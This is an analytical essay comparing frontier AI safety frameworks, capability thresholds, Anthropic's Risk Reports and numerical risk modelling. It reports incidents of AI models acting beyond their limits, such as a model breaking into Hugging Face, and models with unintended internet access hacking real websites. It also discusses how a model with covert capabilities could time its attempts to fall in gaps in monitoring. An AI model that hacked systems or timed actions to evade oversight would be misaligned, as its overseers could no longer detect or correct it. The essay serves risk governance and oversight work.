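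A buffer can also allow for weak elicitation. OpenAI regards any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may later find better ways to use it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the purpose of testing is to find an upper bound, and that OpenAI could estimate one by adding a margin for better elicitation. If outsiders might gain another 10 points in the example above, the alert threshold should fall from 58 to 48. OpenAI says it takes the uncertainty into account, but it doesn't commit to a margin.

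### From scenario to decision at Meta

Meta derives its thresholds from threat scenarios, and a model's level depends on how much it would contribute to one of them. A model is *high* if its release could substantially contribute to any scenario, meaning the model would be a material factor in the outcome. It is *critical* if further development could do so, or if its release could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned setting. Meta calls these "risk thresholds", but it doesn't attach a likelihood to them, so they work more like capability thresholds.

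The levels of the three companies compare as follows.

| Level | What places a model there | Condition for release | Condition for further development |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | It significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | Security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | It creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of route to severe harm | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | Safeguards and security controls, with a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
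| Google, Tracked | It may heighten the risk of significant harm | Acceptable residual risk | Adequate security |
| Google, Critical | It may heighten the risk of severe harm | Acceptable residual risk, with a safety case | Security at a recommended level, or otherwise adequate |
| Meta, high | Its release could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" | Access controls and protection of the weights |
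| Meta, critical | Its development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or its release could uniquely enable one | Safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" | Catastrophic risks within acceptable levels |

One of Meta's cyber thresholds illustrates the method. The outcome Meta wants to prevent is a cyberattack that causes mass casualties or significant financial loss and that AI has made cheaper or easier. In the matching scenario, an attacker compromises an organisation with ordinary defences using much less money or time than the attack would take without frontier AI. One ability that would help is planning and carrying out a whole intrusion undetected.

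Meta first tests for that ability indirectly, using simple hacking puzzles that are cheap to run. It counts a puzzle as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the puzzles in every category, Meta concludes that its risk is "moderate or lower" and doesn't need the more realistic tests. A model can reach 75% without being reliable. If all the puzzles were equally hard, it would need to succeed in only about 13% of single attempts, because 1 − 0.87¹⁰ is about 0.75.

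A model that reaches 75% in any category gets a provisional rating of high, and Meta won't deploy it as planned until harder tests are complete. (One sentence in the framework says instead that models scoring below the bar go on to the harder tests, but the next two sentences make the intention clear.) The harder tests include a simulated corporate network with standard defences. Meta says that a high rating requires "reliable and consistent success", but its example is a model that gets through at least one such network in ten attempts without setting off an alert, which is a much lower standard.

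If the rating stands, Meta must show that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower before release. It checks that the model consistently refuses dangerous requests and tests it again with filters, usage limits and monitoring in place. It also studies whether the ability would help attackers or defenders more, and considers giving defenders access on different terms. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk then approves the release, asks for more tests or requires stronger safeguards. Until April 2026, Meta's stated response to a high rating was "Do not release".

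The first gate in this process is a numerical threshold that anyone could apply. The later gates depend more on judgment, particularly about whether success in a simulated network means the model would be a material factor in a real attack. For security reasons, Meta does not publish the full steps of its scenarios, so outsiders can check the score more easily than the reasoning that connects it to the harm.

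### When a test cannot settle the matter

The main objection to fixed thresholds is that developers name one ability and test another. A model can do well on the substitute tasks and still fail to help anyone, or do badly because the testers chose the wrong tasks.

A threshold's wording can be ambiguous even when the tests are good. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. It also raises the concern that a model could greatly strengthen human attackers before it "automates" anything, the word OpenAI uses for cybersecurity. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Two careful groups of testers could therefore look at the same results and disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

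When a company bases its safeguards on an estimate of a model's abilities, an estimate that is too low can leave the model without them when they are most needed. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

Defenders of thresholds reply that a company should act when it cannot rule out that a model has reached the level. The company then needs evidence that the ability is absent before it can go without safeguards, so doubt leads to more protection. The rule follows because failing to guard against a real ability can cause a larger loss than adding safeguards that prove unnecessary. Let *p* be the chance that the model has the ability, *L* the expected loss if it does and the company does nothing, and *C* the cost of safeguards. If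 the safeguards would prevent the whole loss, they are worth having whenever *pL* is greater than *C*. If the loss would be 50 times the cost of the safeguards, the company should act once *p* exceeds 2%. A company that waited until the ability was more likely than not would accept an expected loss of up to 25 times the cost of the safeguards before acting.

Developers already apply versions of this rule. A model reaches Google's Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness when Google cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. Meta designs its first round of tests to confirm the absence of risk. In its tests for loss of control, Meta treats a model as able to evade monitoring if it cannot rule this out with reasonable confidence. If OpenAI finds that a model performs differently in tests than in real use, its planned responses include assuming a cautious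 upper bound on the model's ability.

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, the company decided to "treat this launch as High" in biology and chemistry and activated the safeguards for that level. This wording allows a company to commit to the safeguards without first proving that the model has crossed the threshold.

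The rule makes uncertainty less dangerous, but it can require more computing. The monitoring OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face breach adds roughly 20% to the computing needed, according to Constantin. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning on every model at least as capable as Sol, one of its own models. This is a simpler kind of threshold because the company only has to compare a new model with one it knows, without proving that either is dangerous.

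Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would also cover almost every model, because no test can prove that an ability is completely absent. Meta's phrase "reasonable confidence" limits the rule, but only loosely. As models improve, they pass the easy tests that once ruled an ability out, so the rule eventually places every new frontier model above the threshold. The threshold then no longer distinguishes between these models, and the decision to release one depends on whether its safeguards are good enough.

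Developers have been less exact about that question. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this standard would be right for any dangerous ability and is therefore not very informative. In Meta's illustrative example, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of questions related to biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical methods of getting round its safeguards. An outsider can check those numbers, but a model could meet the second one and still give unsafe answers up to 60% of the time under those methods.

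OpenAI has begun to ask for evidence of safety without waiting for a model to cross a threshold. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company is working on a framework to turn this into a rule.

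## The case for a written argument about each risk

Anthropic rebuilt its policy around written arguments in February 2026, seven months before OpenAI proposed its rule on safety documentation. Anthropic now publishes a *Risk Report*, which argues that the risk from its models is acceptable and gives outsiders what they need to challenge that argument.

### Why Anthropic moved away from lists

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, linked dangerous capabilities to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to know more by the time models reached those levels.

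When Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy, it said that capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its main example is biology, where its models now pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

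The company had similar trouble specifying safeguards in advance. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it calls a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid". One company may also be unable to put some of the controls in place. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. (It also makes a separate argument about collective action, that one developer's restraint may achieve little if its rivals carry on.)

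The new policy describes what a developer should show and which actors the argument must cover, but mostly lets the developer choose how to show it. For known chemical and biological weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the model or by stealing its weights. For new kinds of weapons, the argument must also cover well-resourced groups. For sabotage by a model, a developer may at first need to show little more than that the model isn't capable of it. Once that is no longer credible, the developer needs other evidence, such as monitoring, restricted access and tests of whether the model tends to deceive people. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them unilaterally, but it does promise to discuss in its Risk Reports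 whether it believes it is meeting them.

Anthropic's experience suggests that lists can work for the next level. The company says it built better filters for dangerous biological content because of the ASL-3 standard, and that it put the standard into effect in May 2025 at reasonable cost. Its case against lists is much stronger for models several generations away, because nobody knows what safeguards those models will need.

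A drawback of the change is that it is harder to check whether a company has made "a strong argument" than whether it runs a particular filter. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and which arguments are adequate. Until that happens, Anthropic mostly judges its own arguments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the policy's central principle is trust, because its standards are flexible and Anthropic can change it at any time.

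### What a Risk Report contains

A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. *Misalignment* here means that a model acts in ways its developer would reject. The main parts are:

- *Threat model identification*: the criteria Anthropic used to choose which catastrophic risks to assess.
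- *Threat model specification*: the threat models themselves, including at least those named in the policy.
- *Evidence*: the results of tests of each model's abilities and behaviour, with any other evidence Anthropic considered.
- *Safeguards*: the measures in place for each model and how well they work.
- *Residual risk*: the absolute risk that remains under each threat model after safeguards, followed by an overall assessment.
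- *Risk-benefit determination*: whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks, and why.

Anthropic must also discuss noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from what the previous report described. If its argument depends heavily on the risks that rival models already pose, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether to approve it. At least 200 employees see the unredacted text.

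Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, describing the situation on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It publishes a separate analysis between reports if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

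Anthropic must get outside review of a report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Trust can also request a review at any time. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report. They normally receive it at about the same time as the board, after the chief executive has approved it, so their comments are more likely to affect the next decision than the current one.

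### The February ratings

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026. Most of the analysis concerned Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model.

| Threat model | Rating | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible | No sign of consistent dangerous goals; too little skill at deception to invalidate the evidence; monitoring |
| Automated research and development | Very low | The model was far from able to automate the work fully |
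| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Filters, vetting of exempt users and protection of the weights |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | The model could not yet help well-resourced groups make such weapons |

For automated research and novel weapons, Anthropic argued mainly that the model lacked the ability. It couldn't argue this for known weapons, because the model had extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry, so its rating of that risk depended on safeguards.

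Anthropic concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because continuing kept the company in a position to do useful things, such as making safer practices feasible and informing the world about AI. Anthropic was counting its place among the leading developers as a benefit, and outsiders may value that place less than the company does.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40%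 would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 1%.

Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR also found a gap in the reasoning, since AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. It accepted the "very low" rating largely because of its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of such automation.

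METR's review shows the value of publishing an argument as well as a rating. If Anthropic had published only the rating, METR would have had little to object to, because it agreed with it. But the review wasn't fully independent, because Anthropic could veto publication during the pilot. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, and METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

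### Why the rating for misalignment rose

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026, covers the period up to July 15. It groups the priority risks into three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. The rating for automated research is also "low", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased internal model, because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

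Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk above "very low", although it thought its arguments would probably still support that rating. In its documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it attributes the change to increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. One of these incidents, OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the search found that models in one evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that there were three incidents of hacking real websites. Anthropic hadn't noticed until it searched. This weakened its argument, which depends on the company noticing when a model misbehaves.

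The size of the increase in risk is hard to judge. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk very low but not fully negligible in a pilot report. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". On June 25, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary rating for its next models from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. Seven weeks later it gave a rating of "low", this time deliberately. Thezvi doubts that any strict definition separates these ratings, and leans towards "medium".

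The August report also revealed a gap in the safeguards against biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The February report had listed real-time filters among the protections behind its rating for known weapons. Thezvi notes that Anthropic retroactively changed a February rating from "very low" to "low". This was probably the rating for known weapons, since the change is in the part of the report on chemical and biological weapons.

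Readers of the February report could have followed the argument and still not known about the gap. METR couldn't have corrected it either, because its review covered only automated research. Someone therefore needs to check the facts in a written argument as well as the reasoning. The reports do at least reveal some errors. Thezvi was sceptical of them at first but now welcomes them, because Anthropic disclosed alarming information that it didn't have to.

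### Eight claims about misalignment

Anthropic divides the risk of misalignment in its August report into parts and argues that each is small. In simplified form:

total risk = risk through listed pathways + risk through unlisted pathways + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment

The listed pathways are the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic examines under this threat model. Their share of the risk is itself a sum over three kinds of misalignment: the kind Anthropic already knows about, unknown severe misalignment that appears in many situations, and unknown severe misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind,

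risk = p × H × u

where p is the probability that it occurs, H the expected harm if it does, and u the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Most of Anthropic's eight claims concern these quantities. But Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Claim 1 is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, which would let a model work against its developer without leaving evidence the developer could detect.

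An invented example shows how much a single mistake could matter. Suppose an analyst estimates p at 1% and u at 10%, so the risk is 0.1% of H. If the model can in fact hide its behaviour, and the correct figures are 5% and 80%, the risk is 4% of H, or 40 times the first estimate. An analyst who treated the two original numbers as separate reasons for confidence would have missed that the same mistake made both too low.

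The argument about monitoring has the same weakness. Anthropic expects that a model would have to try many times before it caused a catastrophe, and that the company would catch at least one attempt. If monitors had an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, they would have an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20. But Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring. If the model made all its attempts in those gaps, making 20 attempts would not increase its chance of being caught.

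Thezvi thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, though much of the evidence comes from tests that a model with covert capabilities might recognise. He rejects Claim 6, that safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit the harm from widespread misalignment that nobody had noticed. He argues that if nobody had noticed the misalignment, Anthropic would probably not have prevented the harm either.

### Can eight pathways be enough?

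Claim 7 is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient, so the risk from unlisted pathways is low. Thezvi finds the list useful but objects that ruling out eight pathways doesn't rule out the rest. Anthropic knew about these pathways when it designed its defences, so it should be best prepared for them. Success against them would be stronger evidence about unknown dangers if they were a "held-out test set", meaning cases the designers had not seen in advance.

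For example, if the listed pathways carried a 0.1% risk and the unlisted ones 0.4%, eliminating the risk from every listed pathway would still leave four-fifths of the total. Anthropic's overall risk rating could therefore be badly wrong even if its argument about each listed pathway were right.

The Hugging Face incident gives the objection some support. Thezvi describes most of what happened at OpenAI as incidental harm, including damage to the training process. Anthropic's February report included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but its August threat model concentrates on intentional harm and excludes honest mistakes. The narrower model therefore leaves out part of what went wrong at OpenAI.

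A defender of Anthropic could reply that some of its safeguards don't depend on the list. Its monitors also look for deception of users, deliberate sabotage of tasks, weakened security and attempts to avoid observation, so they could catch a model on a pathway nobody had thought of. Thezvi himself says that a broad enough version of Claim 1 would help in many areas. And the August rating is higher than Anthropic thought its arguments required, which leaves some room for risks it didn't anticipate.

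This reply is a reasonable argument for general safeguards, but it doesn't show that the list is complete. It also relies on monitoring, and Anthropic had recently failed to notice models on the open internet. Thezvi suggests that monitors should also flag behaviour they can't explain, and that every kind of activity should have at least a small chance of inspection. Anthropic could compare each new incident with the list as it stood beforehand. If incidents kept falling outside the list, Anthropic would have good reason to raise its estimate of the risk from unlisted pathways.

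### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

OpenAI has since taken a step in the same direction. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had paused its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards. The next month, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to document the safety of such runs before continuing them.

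The proposal would make the decision to continue training depend on the argument. Anthropic's Risk Reports come at intervals and sometimes review a decision to use a model internally after the company has made it. Anthropic carries out a separate review before internal use, but according to thezvi, it is much shorter and consists mostly of discussion among key staff, with most or all of the evidence coming from earlier versions of the model. Requiring the argument first gives a developer a chance to stop a dangerous step, but the developer must decide before seeing how the finished model behaves in use.

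## The case for numerical estimates of risk

Anthropic's Risk Reports end in ratings such as "low", and readers can't tell how many deaths or how much damage counts as a "low" risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that someone should first decide what likelihood and severity of harm are acceptable. Developers can then work out which abilities would take a model past that limit.

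Regulators in other industries already set numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, a fault that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, an annual risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such limits, regulators in many industries expect operators to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. Limits on harm also last longer than lists of required equipment, because regulators can apply them to designs invented later.

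### From acceptable harm to a capability threshold

A risk threshold can be used to set a capability threshold, as in this invented example. Suppose a regulator decides that AI may add at most $100 million a year to the damage from one kind of cyberattack. Using a series of increasingly difficult test tasks, analysts estimate that an AI model would add $20 million if it can solve the second task, $60 million if it can solve the third and $180 million if it can solve the fourth. The capability threshold therefore belongs between the third and fourth tasks. To stay within the limit, safeguards for a model that solves the fourth task must prevent at least $80 million of the $180 million, or about 44%.

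Koessler and colleagues think companies setting capability thresholds have mostly asked whether a capability could cause great harm, not how likely it is to do so. A threshold set that way can be too lax, but it can also be too strict if attackers have no access to the model or society has improved its defences. Risk estimates in common units would also let a company compare the different dangers its models pose. Without them, it may unknowingly tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons.

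Someone still has to choose the acceptable level of risk, and other industries offer little guidance. British limits on transporting dangerous substances set the maximum yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people at one in 10,000. Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels set it at one in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. Maritime regulators borrowed a ratio of risk to benefit from aviation and measured the benefit by company revenue. That would work badly for AI, because much of the value of a scientific advance never appears in the developer's revenue. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to choose the level.

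They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the only basis for releasing or withholding a model.

### A model of ransomware

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has built some of the most detailed estimates so far. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. One of the nine is ransomware, in which groups of about ten criminals steal data from small and medium-sized companies, encrypt the companies' files and demand payment.

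The team chose its scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. This gave 560 possible combinations, too many to model, so the team kept realistic, historically common ones in which it expected AI to make a difference, and dropped near-duplicates. The final nine range from amateur phishing to espionage by states.

The next step was to estimate the damage without AI. For ransomware, the team assumed 10 groups, each making 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success:

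10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The 6.4% is itself calculated by multiplying the chances of success at each step, assuming the previous step succeeded, as in the simple pathway arithmetic. The damage consists of $650,000 in recovery costs and an average ransom of $165,000 across all victims, assuming 30% of them pay about $550,000 each. As a check, the team calculated that each group would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, which seemed plausible compared with published figures on criminal earnings.

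To add AI to this calculation, the team had to link test scores to the uncertain quantities. It used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty, picked five from each benchmark and matched each uncertain quantity to one of the two benchmarks. It then asked experts to estimate the quantity, assuming that a given task was the hardest an AI model could reliably solve and that the attackers had full access to the model. Some of the matches are loose. For example, puzzles that partly concern cryptography stand in for skill at extorting a ransom, and the team concedes that neither benchmark suits that step well.

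Risk analysts call this kind of structured questioning *expert elicitation*, which is different from eliciting abilities from a model. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert estimated ten quantities for each of five tasks, making 50 sets of answers. Each set contained a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons at a workshop and answered everything again. This is a version of the *Delphi method*, in which people make separate estimates, compare their reasoning and revise.

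The process takes weeks or months, so the team used human experts only for the ransomware scenario. For all nine scenarios, it also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the roles of five different cybersecurity experts.

Finally, a computer combined the answers by *Monte Carlo simulation*, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each round it picked one expert at random, drew a value for each quantity from the range implied by that expert's answers, and calculated the yearly damage. The table gives the results of 100,000 rounds with the simulated experts. Each range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so it leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of results.

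| Quantity | Without AI (best guess) | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 4 to 58 | 5 to 64 |
| Attacks per group each year | 200 | 71 to 588 | 72 to 712 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.65 million | $0.28 million to $1.8 million | $0.38 million to $1.5 million |
| Total damage each year | $102 million | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

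The most common simulated result for the AI of October 2025 was about $103 million, almost the same as the $102 million estimated without AI. This does not show that AI added nothing, because the $102 million comes from multiplying best guesses, while the simulated results have a long upper tail that pulls their average well above their most common value.

The human experts' answers implied a much larger rise in total risk from AI than the simulated experts' answers did, in places more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. If the human experts are right, the table understates the danger, and the results for the eight scenarios that relied on simulated experts alone may do so too. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) focuses on how to evaluate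 such simulated panels before using them in risk models.

AI raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It lowered the estimates for espionage by states and for ransomware attacks on large companies, but this was partly an artefact of the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower than those used for the case without AI. The narrower ranges excluded some very high values and so reduced the average.

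The estimates are also becoming outdated. The best AI in the table solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and less than a year later OpenAI rated a model Critical in cybersecurity. The last column is probably a better guide to current models, but once models saturate both benchmarks, someone will have to find harder tasks and ask the experts for new estimates.

### Where the estimates are weak

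One objection is that experts disagree too much for their numbers to be useful. Even the simulated experts produced a range whose top figure is about 200 times its bottom figure. One human expert estimated that a quantity would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently having overlooked the figure for its value without AI. Another gave the same answer for every task, however hard.

With a spread this wide, a regulator's decision can depend on which part of the range it uses. Suppose a rule requires the most common result to stay below $150 million. The AI of October 2025 passes at $103 million, and AI that solves both benchmarks fails at $196 million. If the rule instead allows at most a 5% chance that expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion, both fail. A risk threshold therefore has to specify both how much harm it allows and how much certainty it requires.

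Supporters of numerical estimates can reply that the experts would disagree just as much if nobody wrote the numbers down. Writing them down lets others see where the experts differ. In the ransomware study, the human experts' estimates varied much more for the number of attackers and the cost of an attack than for the chances of success. Analysts can look for better data on the first two quantities or ask the expert with the highest figure to explain it.

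Rare events are harder to estimate because they have no *base rate*, or record of how often they have happened before. Ransomware attacks are common enough to count, but mass-casualty biological attacks are not. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts have records of breaches and software flaws, while biosecurity experts have no comparable database of attacks. Because they have to reason about attacks that never took place, the report recommends including specialists in biological weapons and in biodefence on the panel.

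The nuclear industry faced a similar difficulty. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe how a 1975 American study of reactor safety estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident by breaking it down into smaller failures, which engineers can often count even when the accident itself has never happened. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) takes a related approach to AI with *Bayesian networks*, diagrams that link causes to effects and attach a probability to each link. Analysts can build such a network without a history of catastrophes, and can include defences as well as attacks.

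Breaking an event into parts helps only if analysts know something about the parts. The failure rates of reactor components are known, but nobody has comparable records of how terrorists perform with AI. A larger panel of experts would be of limited help. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on how severe the harm from each of many AI risks might be over five years. Averaging that many answers reduces the influence of any one expert, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all share.

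Even the record for common attacks is becoming less useful, because analysts will find it harder to observe what attackers achieve without AI as more criminals adopt it. Jackson and colleagues expect that measuring uplift may eventually require controlled studies with recruited participants.

The estimates can also be wrong in ways that the published ranges don't show. For example, an expert estimating the average damage per attack may have typical attacks in mind. If 99 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $1 billion, that expert may say $1 million when the average is about $11 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably understates the risk when a few extreme events cause much of the harm, and they recommend modelling those events separately.

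Ignoring links between the quantities is another source of error. For example, a tool that makes attacks more likely to succeed may also attract more attackers. Suppose there is an even chance that AI proves very helpful to criminals. If it does, 40 groups each attack once with a 10% success rate, and if it doesn't, 10 groups each attack once with a 2% success rate. The expected number of successes is 2.1, but multiplying the average number of groups by the average success rate gives only 1.5. SaferAI's simulation captures some of this link by taking all the values in a round from the same expert, but it doesn't model the link directly. Ten quantities can be linked in 45 pairs, and Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence, which analysts can rarely justify.

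A sum over nine scenarios also omits the risk from all other scenarios. SaferAI preferred attacks that have been common historically, so its models would miss an entirely new kind made possible by AI. Anthropic's list of eight pathways has the same weakness, but a total in dollars may look more complete than a list.

Precise figures can mislead in other ways. Touzet and colleagues warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight, especially when they look exact. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to choose low inputs, and the calculation may make its choice look objective. Koessler and colleagues suggest that different people estimate different steps, so that nobody can easily steer the total, and that regulators check the results. SaferAI's team advises against using its own exact figures to make decisions.

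The comparison with nuclear power and aviation also has a limit. Touzet and colleagues looked at five industries, including these two, and found that all of them combine probabilities with fixed guarantees against the worst events. Engineers can give such guarantees for a machine they designed part by part, but AI developers can't yet give them for their models. AI safety would therefore have to depend more on a numerical threshold than nuclear safety does.

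### What a verbal rating hides

The best reply to these objections is that a company still estimates risk when it describes it in words. If it calls a risk "low" and releases the model, it has judged that the likelihood and the harm are small enough to accept. Two members of its staff could agree on "low" and not discover until someone asked for a number that one meant a 1 in 100 chance and the other a 1 in 10,000 chance. For a harm of $100 billion, those chances imply expected losses of $1 billion and $10 million.

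Numerical estimates are also easier to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses don't change, analysts know they should re-examine it. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is consistent with almost any result. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, the number of attacks per ransomware group will rise enough for security companies to notice. The team also hopes to publish predictions before controlled uplift studies take place. Those studies would be a cleaner test because, in the real world, AI models and attack patterns change at the same time.

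This reply is a good argument against verbal ratings, but it doesn't justify false precision. Someone who can only place a risk between $10 million and $2 billion should publish that range. A coarser option, which Murray and colleagues attribute to Wisakanto and colleagues, is to sort likelihood and harm into bands that span orders of magnitude. Bands would show the disagreement between estimates of one in 100 and one in 10,000 without implying that either estimate is precise.

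### What the EU Code asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of the most capable models a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs its safety chapter must write scenarios for each severe risk it identifies, build a risk model from them, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate may be a number, a range or a verbal rating, so a developer can comply without producing figures like SaferAI's.

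The Code's fourth commitment, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires signatories to specify in advance which risks they will accept, and to use these criteria to decide whether to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that each developer chooses its own level of acceptable risk. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the assessment before release must include a safety margin for gaps in testing and the chance that people will get round the safeguards.

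Because the Code's risk tiers describe abilities, each developer has to work out how much harm a tier represents. The Code requires "state of the art" methods for this, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define them and that experts haven't agreed on what they are. Developers therefore have considerable freedom to choose a method that gives a convenient answer.

Touzet and colleagues outline a stricter arrangement in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with a level of risk that society has agreed to tolerate. The Code requires risk modelling but sets no common level of tolerable risk. If two developers estimated the same risk for similar AI models, one could release its model and the other could withhold it without either breaking the Code.

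## Which users and which weapons the CBRN thresholds should cover

A developer has to decide who will be using the model before it can say how much harm a given level of ability could cause. For chemical and biological weapons, developers use two threat models. In one, people with basic technical training make a known weapon. In the other, a well-resourced team makes a new one.

Novices far outnumber funded teams, so even a small rise in each novice's chance of success could matter. Funded teams are few, but they might produce something worse than any known weapon. Novices lack knowledge and practice that many ordinary scientists have, whereas Anthropic believes that a funded team mainly lacks a few exceptional specialists.

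### How three companies word their thresholds

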